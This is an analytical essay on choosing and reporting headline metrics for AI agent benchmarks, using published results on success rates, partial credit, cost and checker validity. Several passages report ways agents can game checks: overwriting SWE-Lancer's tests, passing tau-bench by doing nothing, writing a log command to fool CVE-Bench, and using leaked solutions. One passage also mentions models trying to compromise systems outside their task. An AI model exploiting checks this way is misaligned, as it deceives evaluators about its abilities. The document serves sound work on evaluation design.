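| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.590 (0.44–0.73) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2% | 0.58 | 0.443 (0.33–0.54) |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same success rate but differ by 11 points in efficiency on solved tasks. Differences in which tasks they solved probably explain little of this gap, because each model solved 12 of the 14 tasks in all three attempts and one other task in a single attempt.

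The choice of metric also changes the winner. Qwen 3.7 Max has the highest success rate of all 24 models, but GPT-5.5 has the highest utility. This reversal would be unlikely to pass the test above, since Qwen succeeded in 39 of 42 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 37, and their utility intervals overlap almost completely. The highest-ranked model whose utility interval doesn't overlap GPT-5.5's is Gemini 3.5 Flash, at rank 14. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict standard, though. All the models attempted the same tasks, so a test of the difference between two models would probably separate more pairs.

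The overall correlation is high largely because the models' success rates vary so much, from 2% to 93%. The four weakest models succeed in less than 10% of attempts and come last on both metrics. Among the 12 models with the highest utility, success ranges only from 74% to 93% and efficiency on solved tasks from 0.69 to 0.85, so the two factors influence the order about equally. The correlation for these models, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.4.

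Han and colleagues report an even weaker correlation for the same 12 models (−0.161), but they compare success on all 58 tasks with utility on the 14. Their clearest example is MiMo v2.5 Pro, which has the highest success rate on the full set (87.4%) but ranks tenth on utility. On the 14 tasks alone, it ties for seventh on success. Most of its drop from first to tenth therefore comes from the change of tasks, and a fair comparison of two metrics has to use the same episodes for both.

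### Changing the formula and changing what it measures

Peng and colleagues tested agents that analyze industrial quality data in several stages. The agents have to stop or change course when a check shows that the next analysis would be invalid. For example, if inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are defective, there is no point in calculating how well the production line performs.

The headline score starts as the harmonic mean of four quantities: the share of required analyses the agent ran, the share of its analyses that were required, the accuracy of its numbers, and the share of correct decisions about whether to continue. A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lowest value. The agent then loses credit for misusing statistical methods, and it scores zero if it used data it was not allowed to see.

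Peng and colleagues ranked 13 agents by this score and by 11 alternatives. Ten of the alternatives produce the same top three, and their rankings have a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. These ten include the ordinary mean, the lowest of the four quantities alone, and a version that quadruples the penalty for misused methods. The penalty has little effect because it applies in only 19% of episodes and is usually small. The eleventh alternative scores only the decisions about whether to continue. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with the original, and five agents move by at least two places.

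The ten alternatives agree closely because they combine nearly the same quantities. Their agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the formula, but a benchmark that measured something else could rank the agents differently. For instance, the correlation between the headline score and the share of correct decisions to stop or change course is only about 0.63, calculated from the published results. GPT-5.6 Luna is eighth on the headline score but first on these decisions, with 25% correct. It leads by only one decision out of 52, so the top of that ranking is very uncertain.

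### Strict and lenient scoring of decisions

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found much larger disagreements. Eight models investigated suspicious Wikipedia edits, refund and fraud cases in an online shop, and reports to Reddit moderators. Each case ends with a verdict, such as approving a refund or banning a user. The strict score counts only the correct verdict, while the lenient score also gives 0.8 for an acceptable substitute.

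The strict and lenient rankings have a correlation of 0.94 on Reddit, 0.58 in the shop and 0.33 on Wikipedia. Sakib and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules about substitutes:

- On Reddit, substitutes come in pairs, such as "approve" and "no action". All the models gained similar amounts from them.
- In the shop, "flag and monitor" is an acceptable substitute for three different verdicts, so a model that often chooses it earns partial credit on many kinds of case.
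- On Wikipedia, the verdicts form a chain from "revert" to "flag" to "escalate", and the substitutions don't work equally in both directions. A model's gain therefore depends on which way it errs.

Two models show the effect in the shop. The counts follow from their published scores on 50 cases.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Acceptable substitutes | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
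| GPT-5.1 | 5 | **14** | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | **13** | 5 | **26.0%** | **34.0%** |

Lenient scoring shrinks Mistral's lead from 16 points to less than 2. If a substitute earned 0.9 instead of 0.8, GPT-5.1 would lead by 35.2% to 35.0%.

Sakib and colleagues defend the lenient score on the grounds that a cautious verdict leaves the case to a person and avoids the harm of a wrong final decision. Human reviewers also agreed with 94% of the substitutions in a sample of 50. A shop with enough staff to review flagged cases might accept this reasoning, but one that wants to clear its backlog would still have to handle the 14 cases for which GPT-5.1 chose a substitute.

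The exact correlations are uncertain because each is based on only eight models and 30 to 50 cases. With eight models, unrelated rankings can correlate at up to about 0.7 by chance, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.58 means little. The effect of the rules, however, is clear from the verdicts.

### Equal success at different costs

Models with the same strict success rate can solve different tasks and differ in cost. *CRM-Agent-Bench* reports results for 16 systems on 555 customer-management tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all solved 451 tasks (81.26%). GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B tied for last with 357 (64.32%), but GPT-4.1 Nano solved more of the 95 retail tasks (77 to 70), while Nemotron solved more of the 125 customer support tasks (52 to 40). A company that needs an agent for customer support can't choose between them by their overall score.

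Ranking by cost per solved task changes the order far more. GPT-4.1 Nano tied for last on strict success, but its whole run cost $2.14, or about 0.6 cents per solved task. Claude Opus 5 came second with 459 solved tasks, and its run cost $191.00, or about 42 cents per solved task, 69 times as much. GPT-4.1 Nano would therefore rank well ahead of Claude Opus 5. Cost and success don't always conflict, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the most tasks (464) for $16.12, or about 3.5 cents each.

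The benchmark's rankings also change from run to run when the metric stays the same. Its developers ran all 16 systems three times, and the strict success rankings from any two runs correlate at 0.869 to 0.934. A correlation of 0.9 between two metrics taken from separate runs may therefore be below 1 only because of chance variation. Two metrics calculated from the same run share much of that variation, so they should agree more closely.

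### When to expect a different ranking

**Low success rates** can make rankings by strict success and by partial credit differ more, as shown earlier with the completion rate formula. The web-agent results fit this pattern. Average lenient scores were highest on Reddit (64.9%), where the two rankings agreed best, and lower on Wikipedia (53.9%) and in the shop (41.2%), although the different substitution rules also contributed. Low success rates don't have this effect with joint scores, which give failures no credit.

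**Uneven partial credit** can change the order of models even when success rates are moderate. Generous scoring hardly affects a ranking if every model gains about the same amount. On the customer-management tasks, grading only the agent's replies, not its actions, would raise the scores of four systems by 10.5 to 11.0 points each, which would badly overstate their success but hardly change their order.

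When **the top systems are nearly tied**, even a small weight on cost or efficiency could decide which comes first. The eight best customer-management systems, for example, are within 2.9 points of each other on strict success.

**Differences in when models give up** can raise one metric and lower another. In the industrial tasks, Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping early for a good reason would count as finishing. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, the highest of the 13 agents, while its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, the lowest. A benchmark with more tasks that call for stopping would favor GPT-6 Astra over agents that tend to keep going.

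An agent can also appear efficient because it does too little. Nemotron Super 3 120B made the fewest tool calls per customer-management task (2.1) but ranked 14th of 16 on strict success, and it had the most failures from missing or incorrect actions. An efficiency measure that covers only solved tasks can instead favor persistent agents, because it leaves out the actions they spend on tasks they fail. On Feng and colleagues' phone benchmark, such a measure tracked success less closely than one that included failed tasks.

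## How to choose the headline score and report the rest

When metrics disagree, designers need a reason for ranking by one of them, and their choice shows what they think the benchmark is for. For example, according to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), using running time as the main metric implies that the goal is to find the fastest hardware or program, while using accuracy implies that the goal is good predictions.

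*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys 79 benchmarks in which agents do digital work such as programming, office tasks and customer service. The most common metric is the share of successful tasks. Other benchmarks give partial credit, weight tasks by their value, or have experts compare the agent's work with a professional's. The survey treats cost and time separately, and none of its performance metric categories combines success with the number of actions.

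These benchmarks also set different thresholds for success. MCP-Atlas, which tests answers that require several software tools, passes an answer that covers 75% of the required facts. StartupBench counts any score of at least 90 as a success. Neither benchmark's success rate is strict, because a task can pass with some requirements unmet.

### The arguments for each headline

The usual argument for strict success is that people need finished work. *AutomationBench* (2026), which tests agents on workflows across business apps, gives no partial credit because businesses "do not want partially completed workflows". *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 professional tasks, adds that strict success has a clear meaning. It is the probability that an agent, run once on a randomly chosen task, meets every requirement. An average partial score of 60% is harder to interpret, because it could come from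 finishing 60% of the tasks or from doing 60% of every task.

The main objection to strict success is that it discards what happened in failed episodes. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports average partial credit beside the strict rate on AutomationBench, because most of the change between versions of the model during training did not show up in the strict rate. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests agents on research work, failed attempts still passed 52–66% of test cases on average, and those of the strongest models were near the top of that range.

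Defenders of strict success can reply that this justifies publishing partial credit but not ranking by it. *APEX-Agents* publishes partial credit without ranking by it, and recommends it mainly for training. This argument holds as long as some models succeed. When none do, the strict rate can't rank them, but designers should check the tasks before changing the metric. According to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model fails in every one of many attempts is more likely to be broken than too hard.

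There are two arguments for putting completion first. The first is that partial work has value. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which tests agents that repair faults in computer clusters, argues that an agent shouldn't score zero if it detects, diagnoses and partly fixes a fault before time runs out. A human engineer could presumably continue from there. The second, from *Beyond pass@1*, is that only partial credit can distinguish between the models when almost every episode fails.

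The second argument doesn't depend on the first. Anthropic points out that a customer-service agent that identifies a problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund has shown more ability than one that fails at once. But the customer gets no refund in either case. A completion rate can therefore be a good measure of developing ability even when it is a poor measure of usefulness.

Both arguments also depend on the list of requirements, which may omit something essential. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compared checklist results with official pass-or-fail verdicts on 4,455 runs. When a run counted as a pass only if it satisfied every item on its checklist, the result matched the official verdict just 66.4% of the time. The paper also warns that a high partial score can hide one fatal violation.

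Designers can give dangerous mistakes more weight. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives safety checks the largest weights, so an agent can't make up for leaking personal information by completing many routine subtasks. This weighting only helps with mistakes the designers anticipated.

The case for a joint score is that extra actions are part of what the benchmark tests. In a game with unknown rules, they are evidence of slow learning, and for a robot they use up time and battery power.

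But an action count also penalizes useful checks. Suppose a task needs 10 actions. Agent R takes 10 and succeeds 80% of the time. Agent S takes two more actions to check its work and succeeds 90% of the time. With a reference length of 10, Agent R's joint score is 0.80 and Agent S's is 0.90 × 10 ÷ 12 = 0.75, so the more reliable agent ranks lower.

Designers can fix this by counting the checks a careful person would make as part of the reference length. With a reference length of 12 and a cap of 1 on path efficiency, Agent S scores 0.90 and Agent R still scores 0.80. The problem remains if designers can't agree on which checks are reasonable.

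Some evaluators would rather not have a single headline score, because any way of combining metrics involves a judgment about what matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats all failures alike, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or makes an unauthorized purchase. It recommends separate scores for consistency, robustness, safety and how well an agent can predict its own failures. In the Princeton team's study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only marginally, a difference that a single accuracy ranking would not have shown.

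The practical objection to publishing several scores without a headline is that readers will quote one anyway. If a benchmark publishes six scores and doesn't choose among them, each developer can advertise the one on which its model does best. Supporters can reply that the people who quote selectively are at fault, and that a single ranking doesn't help buyers with different needs.

Benchmark designers can avoid combining the metrics by plotting success against cost and marking the systems that no other system beats on both. Xu, Du and colleagues describe this approach, which doesn't require deciding how much extra cost a gain in success is worth. It shows which systems are worth considering, but not whether to prefer a cheap agent or a more successful one. If a benchmark has one main purpose, its designers should make that choice and say why. If it serves buyers with very different needs,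 reporting a set of scores is more honest.

### What developers would optimize

Developers adjust their agents to improve the headline score, so benchmark designers should work out the easiest way to raise it. When Anthropic built tests for web search, it added questions that the model should answer from its own knowledge, because testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

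| Headline score | An easy way to raise it | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success rate | Retry without limit | Actions or cost per task, including failed attempts |
| Completion rate | Collect easy requirements | Strict success rate, and the score for doing nothing |
| State-change share | Make needless changes | Strict success rate and revisited states |
| Success-only efficiency | Abandon hard tasks | Number of solved tasks |
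| Joint score | Skip checks | Strict success rate and harmful side effects |

Retrying can make a weak agent look strong. If each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Retrying is acceptable for a programming task if the agent can test its code before submitting it, but not for a task where every failed attempt sends a real email.

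Using the completion rate as the headline score changes which improvements are worth a developer's time. Suppose every task has ten equally weighted requirements. If an agent learns to meet one more easy requirement on every task, its completion rate rises by 10 percentage points, but it may not finish any more tasks. If it instead learns to finish the 5% of tasks on which it misses only one requirement, strict success rises by 5 points but the completion rate rises by only half a point.

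An agent may earn credit for doing nothing. In the benchmark for computer clusters, avoiding new faults counts for 20% of the score, so an idle agent could earn that 20% unless another rule prevents it. The evaluation of Occamy-1.0 used a version of the AutomationBench scoring that removes this kind of credit.

Measuring efficiency on solved tasks gives developers a reason to make their agents stop early. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), a study of how to test agents with fewer tasks, therefore interprets the number of steps together with the result.

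Measuring progress only on failed tasks has the opposite defect, because the score can fall when the agent improves. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, reports this measure alongside correct answers and efficiency. Suppose an agent fails two tasks, making 90% progress on one and 30% on the other, for an average of 60%. If its developers improve it enough to solve the first task, the average falls to 30%. The measure is useful for studying failures but would be a bad target.

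### A decision procedure

Guidance from public bodies starts with the purpose of the test. The draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency, opens with a section on defining objectives. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to decide before testing why they are running it and what they want to measure, and to justify their metrics accordingly. Designers can apply this advice to the headline score in five steps:

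1. Name the claim that the score must support. "This agent can issue refunds without supervision" needs different evidence from "this agent learns new rules quickly".
2. Ask whether a partial result has value. If the recipient can use it or finish it cheaply, completion can be the headline. Otherwise, start with strict success.
3. Ask whether failure does harm. If it does, report harmful failures separately from harmless ones, and consider setting a limit that every ranked system must meet.
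4. Ask whether actions are costly or are themselves evidence for the claim. If so, use a joint score with an explicit penalty. If they only add a little to the bill, print the cost beside the headline.
5. Check whether scores are close to the floor or the ceiling. The network's guidance notes that a benchmark can't usefully compare models if it is too easy or too hard for them.

This step comes last because it depends on the current models, not on the purpose of the task. If a payments benchmark changes its headline score from strict success to completion because every agent fails, it no longer measures whether agents can make payments. Its designers could publish a completion ranking for now, under a name that makes the difference clear, and say when strict success will replace it. If scores approach the maximum, they can add harder tasks or require agents to succeed in repeated attempts.

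For **a payments agent** that issues refunds without supervision, the headline score should be strict success, because a nearly correct refund is still wrong and a few extra database lookups matter little. The check should confirm that the amount and recipient are correct and that nothing else in the account changed. Consistency matters too, so evaluators should run each task several times and report pass^k.

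Strict success is not enough on its own, because it counts a task handed to staff the same as one done wrong. Suppose two agents each handle 900 of 1,000 refunds correctly. The first passes the other 100 to staff, and the second pays the wrong amount in all 100. Both score 90%, but only the second loses the company money. These errors do occur in practice. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

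The company could rank only agents whose rate of wrong payments is below a limit, but confirming a very low rate takes many attempts. At 95% confidence, an agent with no wrong payments in 1,000 independent attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a wrong payment.

**A document assistant** that drafts reports for a person to review should have completion rate as its headline score, because the reviewer can finish an incomplete draft. Ideally, the weights would reflect how long each fault takes to find and fix. A missing chart is obvious and may take ten minutes to add, while a wrong figure in the middle of a paragraph could take an hour to find. Strict success should appear beside the headline score because it shows how often the reviewer has nothing to correct.

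Xu, Du and colleagues cite a study called READY, which found that agents with comparable accuracy when working alone may need different amounts of human checking to meet the same standard. If the company sends reports out without review, the argument for completion no longer applies and strict success should be the headline score.

The assistant's score should also count results, not steps that match a prescribed route. *PSPA-Bench* (2026) compared both kinds of score with human ratings of phone tasks. The share of actions completed along a reference route correlated at only 0.47 with the ratings, and a score based on completed instructions matched them better. But the raters were judging how complete each run was, so this doesn't show that users value incomplete work.

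**A novel game** should have a joint score for completion and action efficiency as its headline if the claim is that an agent learns unfamiliar rules quickly. Failure does no harm, and the number of actions is part of the evidence, as in ARC-AGI-3. The designers should also report the share of levels completed and, for agents near the maximum score, the raw action counts. If the claim is only that an agent can finish the game, the number of actions is irrelevant and the share of levels completed would be the better headline.

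**A household robot** that fetches objects also needs a joint score, because the owner has to wait and the robot uses power. SPL probably penalizes a slow but reliable robot too heavily. Designers can ask owners how much a delay matters and set the exponent k from the answer. If taking twice as long reduces the value of a delivery by 10%, then 0.5^k = 0.9, which gives k ≈ 0.15. If the score uses relative delivery time instead of path length, a robot that always arrives but takes twice as long as necessary scores 0.90, and one that takes no extra time but fails half its deliveries scores 0.50.

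Collisions and broken objects should stay outside this score. Otherwise, a robot could make up for breaking a glass by arriving sooner.

### Whether the success check is valid

All of these headline scores depend on how well the benchmark recognizes success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to test this. It separates two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the checker passes a result if and only if the task was a success.

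Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The errors were often large enough to change a ranking:

- **τ-bench:** In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o (35%).
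- **SWE-Lancer:** The tests for these programming tasks were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could then score 100% without solving any tasks.
- **KernelBench:** The checker tested programs for graphics processors with different numbers but always with the same data shapes and memory layouts. This overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
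- **OSWorld:** Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Partial credit does not solve these problems, because it comes from the same checks. An efficiency measure could make the first problem worse, since an agent that does nothing uses the fewest actions. For impossible requests, the checker should also require evidence that the agent looked up the rule and gave the customer the right answer.

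Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. One attack makes a database pause and uses the delay to infer its contents. The checker looked for the pause command in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even if the database never executed it. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

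Designers can catch many such errors with a few trial runs before release. *AssetForge* (2026), which generates business tasks for agents, requires that a known correct solution gets full credit, that doing nothing gets little or none, and that the checker accepts valid steps in a different order. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd results. If agents always fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they solve only the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

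Checks can be too strict as well as too lenient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The checker had rejected answers such as 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a move to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. An error that large matters more than most choices between metrics.

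A benchmark can also become invalid after release, for example when someone publishes the solutions. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* and found agents using shortcuts of this kind. Designers therefore need to repeat their checks as tasks and agents change.

### A reporting checklist

Most missing information in benchmark papers is probably an oversight. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. Every score of zero came from an omission, and none from a false statement. The paper therefore recommends software that records the details automatically. A useful report does the following:

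1. **Fix the headline before testing.** Otherwise, evaluators can pick the metric that favors the system they prefer. The same applies to the list of requirements, which *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* freezes before anyone reads a run.

2. **Define an action.** In *DataClawBench*, one step is a round of model output and may include several tool calls. An agent that makes 12 calls in 3 rounds has taken 3 steps by this definition and 12 by a count of calls. With a reference length of 6, its path efficiency would be 2.0 or 0.5. The report should also say whether rejected actions and actions without effect count. Counting both is the safer default, because each uses up a turn, but separate totals let readers apply another rule.

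3. **State the budget and the harness.** *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research in which differences between harnesses exceeded differences between models and reversed their ranking. It also reports preliminary OpenAI experiments on how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The measured rate could fall more than 100-fold when the researchers replaced their test setup with the harness and instructions used in the product. A score therefore belongs to a model and harness together.

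4. **Print numerators and denominators.** A success rate of 88% could mean 37 of 42 attempts or 440 of 500. If there were repeated attempts, the report should give the number of tasks as well. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) adds that nobody can reproduce a pass@k score if the report doesn't give k.

5. **Say how failures enter each figure.** Efficiency on solved tasks needs the number of solved tasks beside it, and technical faults need a rule too. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and the model provider's servers fail during 10 others, its success rate is 40% with those tasks and 44% without them. Lai and colleagues record provider failures separately, so readers can see how much they matter.

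6. **Give intervals and say what they cover.** *FlyAOC* (2026) notes that several influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, reported scores without confidence intervals. Resampling tasks shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks, while repeating the runs shows how much the agent varies. *AutomationBench* reports that scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs. But for an agent that solves half of its 600 public tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way.

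7. **Publish the episode logs.** With them, other researchers can recompute every metric, including ones the designers didn't consider, and look for faulty checks. The Princeton researchers could identify wrong refunds only because they had the transcripts. Logs can also reveal the answers to private tasks. In that case, designers can release the logs for a public subset and give only the scores and action counts for each private task.
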